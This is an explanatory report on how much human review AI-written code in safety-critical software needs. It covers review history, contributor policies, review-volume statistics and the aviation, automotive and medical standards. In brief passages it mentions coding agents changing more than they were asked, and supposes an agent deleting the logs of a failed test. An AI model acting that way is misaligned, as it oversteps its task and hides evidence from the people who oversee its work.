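# How much human review AI-assisted changes to safety-critical software need

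## Safety-critical software, code review and AI assistance

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people, or severely damage property or the environment. Examples include the flight-control program that turns an airline pilot's commands into movements of the wing and tail surfaces, the programs that brake and steer a car, and the program in a pacemaker that controls when it stimulates the heart. The film menu on an airliner's seat-back screens is not safety-critical, because its failure would not hurt anyone.

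Engineers have long asked a colleague to check code before it goes into use. This practice, called code review, is under strain because AI systems now write some of the code and produce it faster than people can read it. An AI-assisted change is a code change that an AI system wrote in whole or in part, whoever submits it. This report covers ordinary mistakes and excludes deliberate sabotage by a person or a model, which needs different defences.

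AI that writes code differs from AI that runs inside the finished product, though the two are easily confused. NASA's handbook page *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* recommends that projects keep AI to non-safety-critical uses unless the responsible authority has approved a safety case (a documented argument that the hazards are under control). That advice concerns models that make decisions in a working system and whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. When a model writes a function in C, the result is ordinary code that people can read, test and trace as they would a colleague's.

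### From defect to harm

A defect is a fault in the code. A failure occurs when the running system does something it must not do, or doesn't do something it must. Many defects never cause a failure, and many of the failures that do occur hurt nobody.

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that Amazon Web Services built with the car supplier AUMOVIO. One example in the paper is a function that must reject engine-speed readings outside the range of 800 to 6,000 revolutions per minute. If the programmer mistakenly types 8,000 for the upper limit, the code contains a defect, but the defect has no effect while readings stay below 6,000. The failure occurs when a reading of, say, 7,000 arrives and the function accepts it. Whether the failure injures anyone depends on what happens next. Another component may reject the reading, the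 driver may notice a problem with the engine and pull over, or the car may act on the reading at motorway speed.

Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, make a similar distinction in computer security: a flaw that lets someone overwrite memory is a hazard, and becomes a risk only if an attacker can reliably exploit it. In safety-critical software, a flaw can cause harm without an attacker if the wrong conditions occur, and a large fleet of cars will encounter many different conditions.

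The severity of a failure and its frequency are separate quantities. Counting failures alone would rank a dashboard clock that resets every morning as worse than a brake controller that fails to respond to the pedal once in ten million hours, even though the clock's resets are harmless and the brake failure may kill someone. Aviation regulators require worse outcomes to be rarer. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI, gives a maximum failure probability for flight control of one in a billion per hour of operation. At that rate, a single system running continuously would fail about once in 114,000 years.

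Engineers can estimate the frequency of at least the common failures by running the software and counting them. They can't measure severity this way, because it depends on what the software controls and whom it affects. The *consequence* of a change is the harm that follows if a defect in it reaches use. Its *audience* is the people who use or depend on the software, considered by how many they are and whether they chose the risk, would notice a fault and could undo it.

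### The path of a change

A change usually starts as a requirement, a written statement of what the software must do. In the engine example, the requirement gives the range as 800 to 6,000. Somebody should question those numbers at this point, because doing so gets harder later. If the engine's true maximum is 5,500, the code and tests can match the requirement, and the reviewer can approve them, even though the maximum is wrong.

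At AUMOVIO, a comment above each function lists the identifiers of the requirements that function serves. In the example, the comment also gives an integrity level, a grade based on possible harm that determines how rigorous development and checking must be. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers in that field must also connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it satisfies each one. Following these links reveals code that serves no requirement and requirements that no code implements.

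Then automated checks run. The compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, flags known bad patterns, such as using a memory address without checking that it is valid. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they catch only the mistakes those inputs expose. If the limit should be 6,000 revolutions but the programmer typed 8,000, a test at 3,000 still passes, while a test at 6,001 exposes the mistake. An author who wrongly believes the limit is 8,000 will test at 8,001 and see a pass. Independence means having a different person, team or system check the author's work, because they are less likely to make the same mistake.

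The developer now submits a pull request, a proposed set of code changes for others to review before it joins the shared code. In human review, a person other than the author examines the change and decides whether to accept it. A reviewer can catch problems that the checks miss. For example, when the engine function finds a bad reading, it stores an error code and stops. If the code that called the function ignores the error code, the safeguard has no effect, but every test of the function itself still passes. If no other test covers the calling code, this is a silent defect, one that every available check misses. A reviewer who knows the calling code may spot it, but one who looks only at the changed lines probably won't.

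Two changes that each pass their tests alone can fail when merged, and rerunning the tests on the combined code catches some of these failures. Before release, teams test the whole system in simulation, on a bench with real hardware, and in a vehicle. *AI Coding Assistants*, the PX4 open-source drone autopilot's rules for contributors who use AI, requires them to state exactly which of these tests they ran. Aircraft certification adds tests under abnormal conditions: failed equipment, invalid inputs, and degraded sensor data. Such tests can reveal timing and hardware problems that are not visible in the code, but users will encounter any defects the tests miss.

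### Inspection and pull-request review

"Review" has meant different things. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, trace the formal version to Michael Fagan, who introduced code inspection in 1976 and refined it on IBM projects. Fagan's process had set roles (designer, coder, tester, and a moderator who led it) and five steps (overview, individual preparation, meeting, rework and follow-up). Participants worked from written checklists and recorded each defect, and the code could not move to the next stage until someone had verified the rework. Fagan reported that inspections found most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%.

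The meeting was the weakest part of the inspection. Lawrence Votta found that people spotted most defects while preparing alone, and a later comparison of inspections with and without meetings showed no significant difference in detection. Open-source programmers were scattered across the world and could not meet, so they reviewed each other's work by email. GitHub, which launched in 2008, made the pull request the standard form of code review. Today a reviewer typically opens the change in a web browser, reads the altered lines, comments, and approves the change or asks for a revision. In the practice that Kamalı and colleagues describe, this took between a few hours and a day, often after automated checks had filtered out changes that did not build or failed their tests.

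The research on meetings is good evidence that teams can drop the meeting. It provides much less evidence about the checklist, assigned roles and verified rework, which lightweight review also loosened. Fagan's 80% figure comes from a procedure that most pull requests never go through, so it would be a mistake to expect the same from an ordinary approval.

Code review also has purposes other than finding defects. Kamalı and colleagues list enforcing coding standards, mentoring junior developers and spreading knowledge of the system around a team. A second person who has read the brake code can repair it when its author is on holiday. Review also makes a named person accountable for accepting the change. A machine could find every defect a human reviewer would find and still not serve these other purposes, so anyone arguing about replacing reviewers needs to specify which purpose they mean.

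### Forms of AI assistance

Code completion is the oldest form of AI assistance still in use. The tool proposes the next few lines as the developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores them. The developer has already decided what the function is for and where it belongs in the program, and so still has the design in mind, but can miss a wrong detail, such as a plausible but incorrect value of 8,000.

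With chat, the developer describes a problem and gets back a block of code, usually with an explanation. The developer knows why the code is needed but may not know why it is written that way until they read it.

An agent reads the project's files, edits several of them, writes and runs tests, corrects its own errors and prepares a complete change. The person who gave the instruction may know only what they asked for and that the tests passed. They can learn more only by reading the result afterwards, which puts the nominal author in much the same position as a reviewer. The extreme case is "vibe coding", the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's term for stating one's intent in plain language and accepting the code with little or no editing. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), a guide from a regulatory consultancy, discusses that practice for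 medical devices.

This ordering of completion, chat and agents is an inference from how the tools work. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which assistants subtly changed how developers comprehend programs. That finding is consistent with the inference but does not rank the three kinds of tool.

Losing engineers' understanding of the code matters because some of what they know isn't written in the functions themselves. Zinovyeva and colleagues ran simple pattern checkers over AUMOVIO's production code and over AI-generated versions of the same functions. In C, the human code averaged 2.45 violations of the coding rules per function, against 1.22 for the best AI configuration. After examining the outputs, the researchers concluded that the lower count did not mean the AI's code was safer. Engineers often left out a check because they knew that another part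 of the program already guaranteed the property, whereas the AI re-checked everything, which lowered its violation count. In C++, where the rules relied more on the company's own design conventions, the human code had the fewest violations, at 0.84 against 1.25. A reviewer who wonders whether a missing check is a defect can ask the engineer who left it out, but if an agent wrote both the function and the code that calls it, there may be nobody who knows the answer.

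PX4 responds to this by making the human submitter the author, who must understand and be able to explain every line, and must name the AI tool and model in each commit. NASA JPL's *F´ Generative AI Usage Guidelines*, which govern contributions to a framework for spacecraft flight software, likewise require disclosure of AI use and make contributors accountable for everything they submit. Under rules like these, the submitter's own reading is part of authorship, so human review still requires a second person.

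### AI coding tools in safety-critical industries

The PX4 and JPL rules are evidence of adoption because both projects welcome AI-assisted contributions to flight software. The rules do not show how many such contributions the projects receive. For cars, *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025) reviewed around 60 public research works and concluded that the industry was beginning to adopt generative AI, especially for writing code.

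In the small AUMOVIO pilot, nine developers used the assistant for two weeks on live production projects. Four used it daily and four rarely. Five said its output conformed to their rules most of the time, and one said it always did. The developers also used its checking tool on code that people had written. The pilot shows that engineers use such tools on real automotive work, but not how much of the generated code ends up in cars, because the researchers did not record whether any of it went into the product.

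General Motors has reported a much higher figure. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors in 2026 that AI generates nearly 90% of its autonomy team's code, according to Jalopnik's *Almost 90% Of GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Code Is AI-Generated* (2026). The team is building a driving system, due in 2028, that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. Every day the team also runs simulations equivalent to about 100 years of human driving, and Barra's figure does not separate code that will steer the car from code that supports the testing.

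Vendor surveys also don't separate safety-critical software from other software. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* (2026) reports a survey by RunSafe Security, which sells protection for embedded software. In the survey, 83% of respondents had put AI-generated code into production systems, at least in limited cases. Embedded software is the kind that runs inside devices, and much of it is not safety-critical.

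AI is also being used for work around the code. At a June 2026 workshop on Linux in safety applications, Charrier (2026) of the embedded-software company Wind River presented *AI-Based Tooling*, which listed uses including writing requirements for existing code and generating tests from plain-language descriptions. Charrier also asked whether such a tool could be "qualified" without human involvement. Qualification means that a certifying authority accepts a tool's output without someone checking it again. A probabilistic tool fits poorly with rules written for tools that produce the same output every time.

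### Three positions and four questions

One view of how much human review AI-assisted changes need is that a person should read every line, whether a human or an AI wrote it. Another is that the amount of review should depend on who uses the software and how serious a failure would be, so an expert would read a brake controller's code slowly, while an internal log viewer would get a glance or no review. The most radical view is that tests, AI reviewers and formal verification should replace human reading. AI reviewers are models that examine a change and report defects or give a verdict, and formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that code meets a written specification.

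People who hold these positions disagree partly about values, such as who should answer for a death. Much of the disagreement, though, turns on four questions that evidence can bear on:

1. What can testing show about failures that are severe but very rare? If the answer is "little", replacing readers with tests is hard to defend for flight controls.
2. How well do people find defects in AI-written code? Reading every line is worth its cost only if readers catch things, and automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking, may mean that they catch less than they suppose.
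3. How well do AI reviewers do, and do they miss the same defects as the AI that wrote the code?
4. Can anyone recognise the dangerous changes in advance? Scaling review to consequence depends on it, because a change that somebody wrongly sorts into the harmless pile gets the least attention of all.

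## The case for a person reading every line

Some of the clearest statements of this position come from open-source projects whose software steers real vehicles. PX4, a drone autopilot, requires contributors to be ready to defend every line in review and to take responsibility for the code's safety, whichever tool they used. ArduPilot, another drone autopilot, requires contributors to understand every line and doesn't let them answer a reviewer's criticism with "The AI wrote it". Autoware's *AI contribution policy*, which governs a family of open-source self-driving software, is the most demanding of the three. It requires contributors to read every line before submitting it and to be able to explain any part in their own words without help from an AI.

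Autoware's maintainers want to protect their reviewers. They aren't hostile to AI, and many of them use coding agents every day. But although AI makes a change easier to produce, somebody still has to understand it, and a contributor who submits unread code passes that work on to a volunteer.

Because the submitter counts as the author, the full position is that both the submitter and an independent reviewer who can refuse the change should read all of it. Autoware allows for the independent reading with its "maintainer test", which is whether a colleague could review the change line by line without AI help and safely modify it in two years. The Linux kernel's rules and the Zephyr Project's *Contribution Guidelines*, which cover an operating system for small devices, are looser. Both make the submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code but don't specify how closely.

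Experienced maintainers evidently think it's worth requiring a person to read every line. That doesn't establish that people do the reading, or that it catches many problems. PX4 relies on contributors' good faith even for disclosure of AI use, because its reviewers can't reliably detect it.

### Understanding the code

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, a May 2026 post, Diomidis Spinellis argues that writing code by hand used to act as a "control gate". Programmers who don't understand an unfamiliar program usually can't make a non-trivial change to it, and they discover this when the attempt fails. An AI-written change has already passed the automated tests when it arrives, so the person accepting it has to judge for themselves whether they understand it.

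People are bad at judging how well they understand something. Spinellis cites research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers. People overestimate their grasp of explanations more than their knowledge of facts or procedures, and a reviewer needs explanations, such as why a function takes a lock or what happens if a message arrives late. Spinellis expects junior programmers to be most at risk because they lack the skills to judge the code.

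This is a good argument against skimming, but less clearly one for reading every line, because a person can read every line and still wrongly believe they understood it. Spinellis doesn't call for reading every line either, and ends by urging reviewers to be more vigilant. Autoware's demand for an unaided explanation addresses the problem more directly, though it only works if reviewers ask for one. Someone who feels confident after reading a file alone may discover, halfway through explaining a function to a colleague, that they can't explain it.

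Engineers also need to understand the code after release. The software engineer Addy Osmani asks how an on-call engineer will debug code at two in the morning if its own author can't say why it works. If a fleet of cars has an unexplained braking fault and nobody understands the code, somebody must learn it before they can fix the fault. Meanwhile, the cars either keep driving with the fault or stay off the road.

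### Mistakes that look right

Human programmers mistype, forget cases, misapply rules and get overloaded. Spinellis thinks a reviewer can catch most of the resulting errors by thinking differently from the author. A language model, by contrast, generates code from probable next tokens (fragments of text), so its faulty code tends to look like correct code.

Suppose a drone must switch to its backup altitude sensor when the main one stops updating. An AI agent writes a function that checks whether the main sensor's reading is a valid number. A frozen sensor keeps returning its last reading, which is a valid number, so the drone never switches. The names are sensible and the comment above the function describes the requirement correctly, so a reader who skims sees the expected sensor check and moves on. To notice the problem, the reader has to read the condition and work out what it does when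 the sensor freezes.

About half (51%) of the 203 AI coding agent users surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking AI code, and 39% often got plausible but incorrect output. The researchers recruited respondents in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a service that pays research participants. The sample isn't representative of developers in general, though 65 respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm.

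The survey records what people find difficult, but it can't show whether a slow reader would have caught the defects that a fast one missed. The argument from plausibility depends on that being true. If AI mistakes are convincing enough, careful readers will approve them too. Experiments that plant or track defects can measure whether slower reading catches more of them, and a later section covers those experiments.

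### Building the wrong thing

A program can do exactly what its author intended and still not meet its requirements. For example, a drone might be required to descend and land when it loses its satellite position. An AI agent could treat this like a lost radio link and write a function that flies the drone back to its launch point, along with tests confirming that the drone turns for home. The tests would pass, but the drone can't find its way home without a position. Anybody who reads the code and knows the requirement would see the mistake quickly.

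In the survey by Wu and colleagues, this sort of misunderstanding was the most common reason developers stepped in while an agent was working: 65% did so because it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. ArduPilot tries to prevent the problem earlier by instructing AI assistants, in its guidelines, to stop and flag the matter for a person when unsure about control loops, failsafes or how sensor data is combined.

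Reading every line helps a reviewer catch changes that an agent made without being asked. Just over half the developers (51%) had intervened because an agent changed more than they requested. A reviewer who checks only the expected parts of a forty-file change will miss an unrequested edit anywhere else. This is a better reason for complete reading than catching a wrong objective, which the reviewer of the drone function could have done from the requirement and the names of the tests.

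Reading every line covers only the code. An agent also runs commands, reads files and changes settings, and some of these actions leave no trace in the change that reaches the reviewer. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action. Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type without looking closely. The developers working on safety-critical systems reported doing this more often than the others for six of the seven types. So a team could read every line and still not know that an agent had deleted the logs of a failed test.

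### Answering for the code

If a car's software kills someone, somebody has to explain how the code was approved. An AI model can't be disciplined or sued, and can't lose a professional licence. Supporters of line-by-line review conclude that a person must take responsibility for each change, and that nobody can honestly do so without reading it.

The Zephyr Project and the Linux kernel both forbid AI agents from signing off contributions, on the ground that only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. This certificate declares that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. It concerns copyright, so a contributor could truthfully sign it for unsafe code. In the PX4 drone autopilot project, signing off also certifies that the contributor has personally reviewed the change.

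Engineers who are accountable for a change have a reason to read it, but they also need enough time. If a manager makes an engineer answerable for 10,000 new lines on a Friday afternoon, the engineer may well sign without reading them all, which gives the company someone to blame but makes passengers no safer.

Reading the code may not be the only honest basis for a signature. Engineers routinely take responsibility for programs without reading the machine code that a compiler produces, and PX4 classes AI assistants with compilers as development tools. I think the comparison fails because a compiler translates source code that already settles what the program will do, so a person who has read the source knows what they are signing for. A request in plain English leaves many of those decisions to the model, and somebody has to find out what they were. They could do that by reading the code,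 or perhaps with a precise specification and a machine-checked proof. The accountability argument therefore shows that the signer needs good grounds, but not what those grounds must be.

### What inspection achieved, and what it costs

The historical case for careful reading rests on formal inspection. Fagan himself reported that inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, cites 2008 research by Capers Jones in which formal inspections found 60 to 65% of latent defects, while most forms of testing found around 30%.

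Those percentages are a reason to keep both inspection and testing. In a program with 100 defects, inspection at Jones's rates would leave 35 to 40. If testing then caught 30% of those, about 25 to 28 would remain. This assumes testing is equally good at finding the defects that inspectors miss. It may do better, by exposing timing faults that nobody could see by reading the code, or worse, by mostly finding the easy defects again. Either way, a process that leaves a quarter of the defects in place isn't enough by itself for a flight-control program. The figures also predate AI-written code and come from formal inspections rather than ordinary pull requests.

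Reading at that depth is slow. Suppose a reader covers 150 to 200 lines an hour, which allows 18 to 24 seconds for each line, including the time spent looking up the functions it calls and checking it against the requirement. A change of 10,000 lines then takes

- 10,000 ÷ 200 = 50 hours at the faster pace
- 10,000 ÷ 150 ≈ 67 hours at the slower one

for each reader. Two readers, the submitter and an independent reviewer, need 100 to 133 hours between them. Few people can read code attentively all day. Someone who manages four hours a day would need about two and a half to three and a half working weeks. Doubling the pace would halve the bill, but a reviewer who rushes can't assume that Jones's percentages still apply.

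The maintainers of OCaml, a programming language, rejected an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines. Osmani says they did so because nobody had time to review it, and that the code wasn't necessarily bad. At the rates above, one person would have needed 65 to 87 hours to read it.

### The volume objection

The main objection to reading every line is that there are now too many lines. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) cite a 281% rise in lines of code added after projects adopted an AI agent and a 91% rise in the time teams spend reviewing each pull request. They also cite a developer who submitted as many pull requests in three days with an agent as in the previous three years without one. Both percentages are weaker evidence than they appear when traced to their sources.

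The 281% comes from He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*. They found 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, by searching for its configuration files. They compared these projects' changes after adoption with those in similar projects without Cursor over the same months. The 281% is the peak increase, which the paper dates to the first month after adoption in one place and the second in another. The gain had disappeared after two months. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by 28.6%, and the number of commits (saved sets of changes) didn't rise significantly.

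Most of these projects were also small, and half had three contributors or fewer. The most common language was TypeScript, which programmers mainly use for web applications. Some developers probably tried Cursor enthusiastically, then gave it up. He and colleagues found a continuing increase in the months when developers were still adjusting its configuration. Their data end in August 2025, and agents have improved a lot since, so the average may understate what a committed team can produce now.

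A well-run team that reads every line could absorb the average increase in output, but not the peak. Five engineers who together write 10,000 lines a week can read each line once if each of them spends ten hours a week reading at 200 lines an hour. The average increase of 28.6% would add about 14 hours of reading a week, or just under three hours each. The peak increase of 281% would bring the total to about 38,000 lines a week, and reading them would take each engineer 38 hours, about a full working week.

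Reviewers have more code to read, and it is somewhat harder to follow. In the same projects, a score for how difficult the code was to follow rose by about 42% and stayed up. Much of that increase came from the programs getting bigger. After allowing for size and other changes in the projects, He and colleagues estimated that adopting Cursor increased complexity by 9%.

The 91% comes from Faros, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams. Its study of more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams also found that AI use was correlated with 98% more merged pull requests. Faros' *Lab vs. Reality* explains that the study looked for correlations between AI adoption and the records of ordinary work. Teams that adopted AI heavily may have differed in other ways, so the 91% figure doesn't show that AI caused the whole rise.

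Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* reports newer and more dramatic figures, based on 22,000 developers. Median time in review was 441.5% higher under high AI adoption than under low adoption, and pull requests were 51.3% larger. But Faros presents time in review as a measure of how work flows through a team, which would normally include the days a change spends waiting for someone to open it. Longer queues can therefore raise the figure even if reviewers read no more slowly or carefully.

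Some teams respond to the queue by skipping the reading. Faros found 31.3% more pull requests merging without any review under high adoption. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in public GitHub projects. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. They warn that such trends can reverse under equally defensible choices of analysis, such as whether to count the developer who ran the agent as a reviewer. In their sample, that developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while 21.5% of human-written ones were examined only by their author. A safety team that wants two readers per line has more reason to worry about the 40.1% than about the disputed trend,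 because those changes had no independent reader even though somebody had read the code.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-generated code, and 55% found large or multi-file changes hard to review. Half required extra human review for high-risk changes. Only 21% said they relied on another developer when reviewing agent-written code.

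The 69% figure reflects these developers' opinion about the pace at which they currently let agents write code. It is compatible with the conclusion that reading every line is obsolete, but also with the opposite conclusion that the agents are producing too much.

### Writing no faster than people can read

Anyone who draws the second conclusion can reply that a safety-critical team should slow the writing down. Autoware comes close to this. According to its policy, the time it took to write a large change used to limit its size, and AI has removed that limit without making the change any easier to read. Contributors must therefore keep each pull request small enough for a person to follow, and open only as many as they can finish. PX4 refuses large AI-generated refactors (rewrites meant to leave behaviour unchanged) that nobody requested. He et al. suggest building this restraint into the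 tools, so that an agent produces less when a project's complexity passes a healthy threshold.

Small pull requests are easier to read, but they don't reduce the total review time. Ten changes of 1,000 lines take the same 50 to 67 hours as one change of 10,000. Splitting a change can even hide problems in how the pieces fit together. To reduce the hours, a team has to produce fewer lines. Autoware asks contributors to make a change as simple as possible and then trim it, and agents could do this before anyone starts reading. A team could also limit how many new lines it accepts. For the five engineers in the earlier example, the limit would be 10,000 lines a week, and agents that reached it early would have to wait until the next week.

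Having both the submitter and an independent reviewer read every line gives up some of the benefit of AI, but not all of it. The submitter reads the agent's change instead of writing it by hand, and the independent review takes the same time either way. The team therefore saves time whenever the submitter can read the change faster than they could have written it. Reading 10,000 lines takes the submitter 50 to 67 hours, and very few engineers could write and debug that much braking code in under two weeks.

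The calculation holds only if the submitter would understand the code as well from reading it as from writing it. If Spinellis is right about how easily people overestimate what they have understood, the submitter may also need to trace the code by hand, try variations and explain it to somebody else to reach that level of understanding. That could take two or three times as long as reading alone. This would reduce the saving, though I doubt it would eliminate it for most safety-critical code.

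Delaying a change until someone has read it can endanger people as well as cost money. If a car maker knows that a defect can disable the brakes, people keep driving the defective cars while the repair waits for review. A team can reduce this delay by reviewing urgent repairs first, and they are often small. Competition is harder to deal with. A company that writes code only as fast as people can read it may lose to one that doesn't, at least until the faster company has a serious accident, and an engineering manager can't fix that alone.

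The volume objection doesn't rule out line-by-line reading for a small body of code that can kill people, because the team can choose to generate less. The objection is much stronger against applying the rule to everything a safety-critical company writes. If its engineers can read 10,000 lines a week, reading 2,000 lines of improvements to an internal log viewer would take ten hours that they could have spent on the brake controller.

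## How safety standards grade review by severity of harm

The main safety standards require more scrutiny for a brake controller than for an internal log viewer. Before anyone writes the code, engineers work out what harm its failure could cause and assign it an integrity level. Higher levels carry more duties. These duties differ between industries, and they specify what a check must establish more often than how closely a reviewer must read.

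IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, from those on factory presses to those in chemical plants. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A continuously operating system at the highest level, SIL 4, must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, and each level down allows ten times as many. Because nobody can calculate such a rate from source code, the standard lists techniques for software, such as design reviews and static analysis, and recommends them more strongly at higher levels. The car industry adapted this scheme for its own standard, while aviation developed a separate one.

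### Aircraft

Airliner software follows DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA publishes jointly with its European counterpart. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it as one way to show that software is fit to fly. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) allows a manufacturer to propose another way if the agency agrees that it is equally safe.

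Safety engineers start with an aircraft function, such as moving the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, and ask what would happen if it failed in each possible way. Losing that function completely could cause a crash, so the failure condition is catastrophic and the software is Level A. A frozen seat-back film menu would not affect the flight, so the menu software is Level E. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how many of those require independence.

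| Level | Failure condition | Typical effect | Objectives | With independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew much less able to cope | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | Much smaller safety margin, perhaps minor injuries | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | Inconvenience, or slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 5 |
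| E | No effect | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

These counts come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aviation software. Other published tables have the same objectives but list 30, 18, 5 and 2 of them as needing independence at levels A to D. The difference is three at every level, so the tables probably count the same three objectives differently.

In both sets of figures, greater danger near the top of the scale mostly changes who does the checking. Moving from Level B to Level A adds only two objectives but raises the number needing independence by 12. Lower down, the move from Level D to Level C adds 36 objectives, and only three more need independence.

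At Levels A and B, someone other than the author must confirm that the source code meets its low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from directly. At Level A, an independent person must also confirm that the code fits the planned architecture and is accurate and consistent, which includes checking for problems such as arithmetic overflow and missed deadlines. Level C requires the same three checks, but the author may do them.

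At Level D, where a failure would cause only inconvenience, the manufacturer doesn't have to submit source code as evidence. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that the main benefit is that manufacturers can more easily use purchased programs whose suppliers don't share the source code. The manufacturer must still test such a program against its requirements and, if the program shares a computer with more critical software, show that it can't interfere with that software. At this level, aviation standards already allow software whose code nobody at the aircraft manufacturer has read.

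The standard assigns levels to functions, so even a one-character edit to Level A code must meet Level A requirements. When a manufacturer modifies software approved under older versions of the standard, EASA expects a change impact analysis, which sets out how far the change extends, what it could affect and what the team must verify again. The analysis may show that a small edit to one module requires new tests of three others.

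### Cars

ISO 26262, the car standard, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. Software that needs no safety grade falls into a fifth category, QM, for ordinary quality management. Engineers derive the level from three ratings: how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how well the driver or others could avoid the harm.

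Suppose the brakes don't respond when the driver presses the pedal while approaching stopped traffic at 100 kilometres an hour.

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive. A crash at that speed rates S3.
- Exposure runs from E1, for very rare situations, to E4, for those that arise on almost every drive. Braking from speed rates E4.
- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of people could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could. Few drivers would think of the parking brake in time, so this rates C3.

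The standard gives the result in a table, but adding the numbers produces the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM. Here, 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the brake software is ASIL D. If the failure removed only part of the braking force and trials showed that 95% of drivers could still stop in time, controllability would improve to C2 and the level would drop to ASIL C.

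The grade depends partly on the people affected, because controllability depends on what they can do once something goes wrong. The number of people at risk matters much less. S3 covers one death or several, and under the standard, engineers ignore how many cars carry the system when they rate exposure. A brake controller in 500 sports cars therefore gets the same level as one in five million family cars.

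The kind of review ISO 26262 recommends depends on the ASIL. For ASIL A, it highly recommends a walk-through, in which the author takes colleagues through the code. From ASIL B upwards, it highly recommends inspection, the more formal procedure that Fagan introduced at IBM. At C and D, it also recommends formal verification and no longer recommends walk-throughs. An ordinary pull-request approval is far less rigorous than an inspection, so a car maker that relied on approvals alone for its brake software would have to justify using them instead of inspections.

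### Medical devices

IEC 62304 divides medical device software into three classes. In Class A, a failure can't injure anyone, and in Class B it could cause a non-serious injury, as MathWorks' *What Is IEC 62304?* sets out. Class C covers possible death or serious injury, and IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Guide* notes that the depth of review and testing increases with the class. In practice:

- For Class A, the manufacturer plans the work, writes requirements, tests the finished software against them, and controls changes and problem reports. It has no duty to verify each unit of code separately.
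- Class B adds an architectural design, verification of every unit against acceptance criteria, and tests of the units working together.
- Class C adds a detailed design for each unit and its interfaces. Where relevant, the unit checks must also cover such things as fault handling, memory overflows and behaviour at boundary values.

The program that times a pacemaker's pulses would be Class C. Even for Class C software, the manufacturer chooses how to verify each unit, and may test it, read the code or do both.

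Safeguards outside the software can lower the software's class. IEC's *Amendment 1*, from 2015, made the classification depend on risk, so a manufacturer can take into account a safeguard such as a mechanical valve that stops an infusion pump from delivering a dangerous dose, whatever the software does.

A draft second edition of IEC 62304 would make the grading coarser. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), Level I would essentially replace Class A, and Level II would replace both B and C. Software that could cause a minor injury would therefore share a level with software that could kill a patient. Some specialists want to keep the distinction. The Johner Institute reports that a German standards committee has discussed letting manufacturers restore something like Classes B and C in their own development plans for Level II.

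The new edition isn't yet in force. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), updated in October, warns that the proposals may still change. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2 changes* describes the text as stable and puts publication in early to mid 2027.

None of the classes limits how fast a team may work. Innolitics points out that IEC 62304 requires activities such as planning, verification and risk management but doesn't set their pace. A team whose agents produce a new version every day can comply if it completes the required activities for each version it releases. Verification is likely to take up more of the schedule as writing code gets faster.

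### Code that comes from a tool

The same duties apply to AI-written code, but regulators also ask whether the tool that wrote it needs approval. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output for safety without that check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. Similarly, under ISO 26262 a tool needs no qualification if the team can be highly confident of catching its errors.

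An unqualified AI model can therefore write Level A flight software, provided the team does all the verification it would do for a colleague's code. If the team drops the independent check against the low-level requirements because the model is nearly always right, it is relying on the model and would have to qualify it. A team can thus use an unqualified coding assistant only if its output goes through human review or another check that regulators accept.

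Aviation sets five tool qualification levels, based on what the tool could do wrong and the level of the software. A tool that writes part of the flight software could insert a defect. If the software is Level A and nobody verifies the tool's output, the tool needs TQL-1, which is about as demanding as Level A itself. A tool that only checks code can miss a defect but can't create one, so it normally needs only TQL-5. Pothon explains that the requirement rises to TQL-4 for Level A and B software if the manufacturer also uses the tool's results to justify skipping another step.

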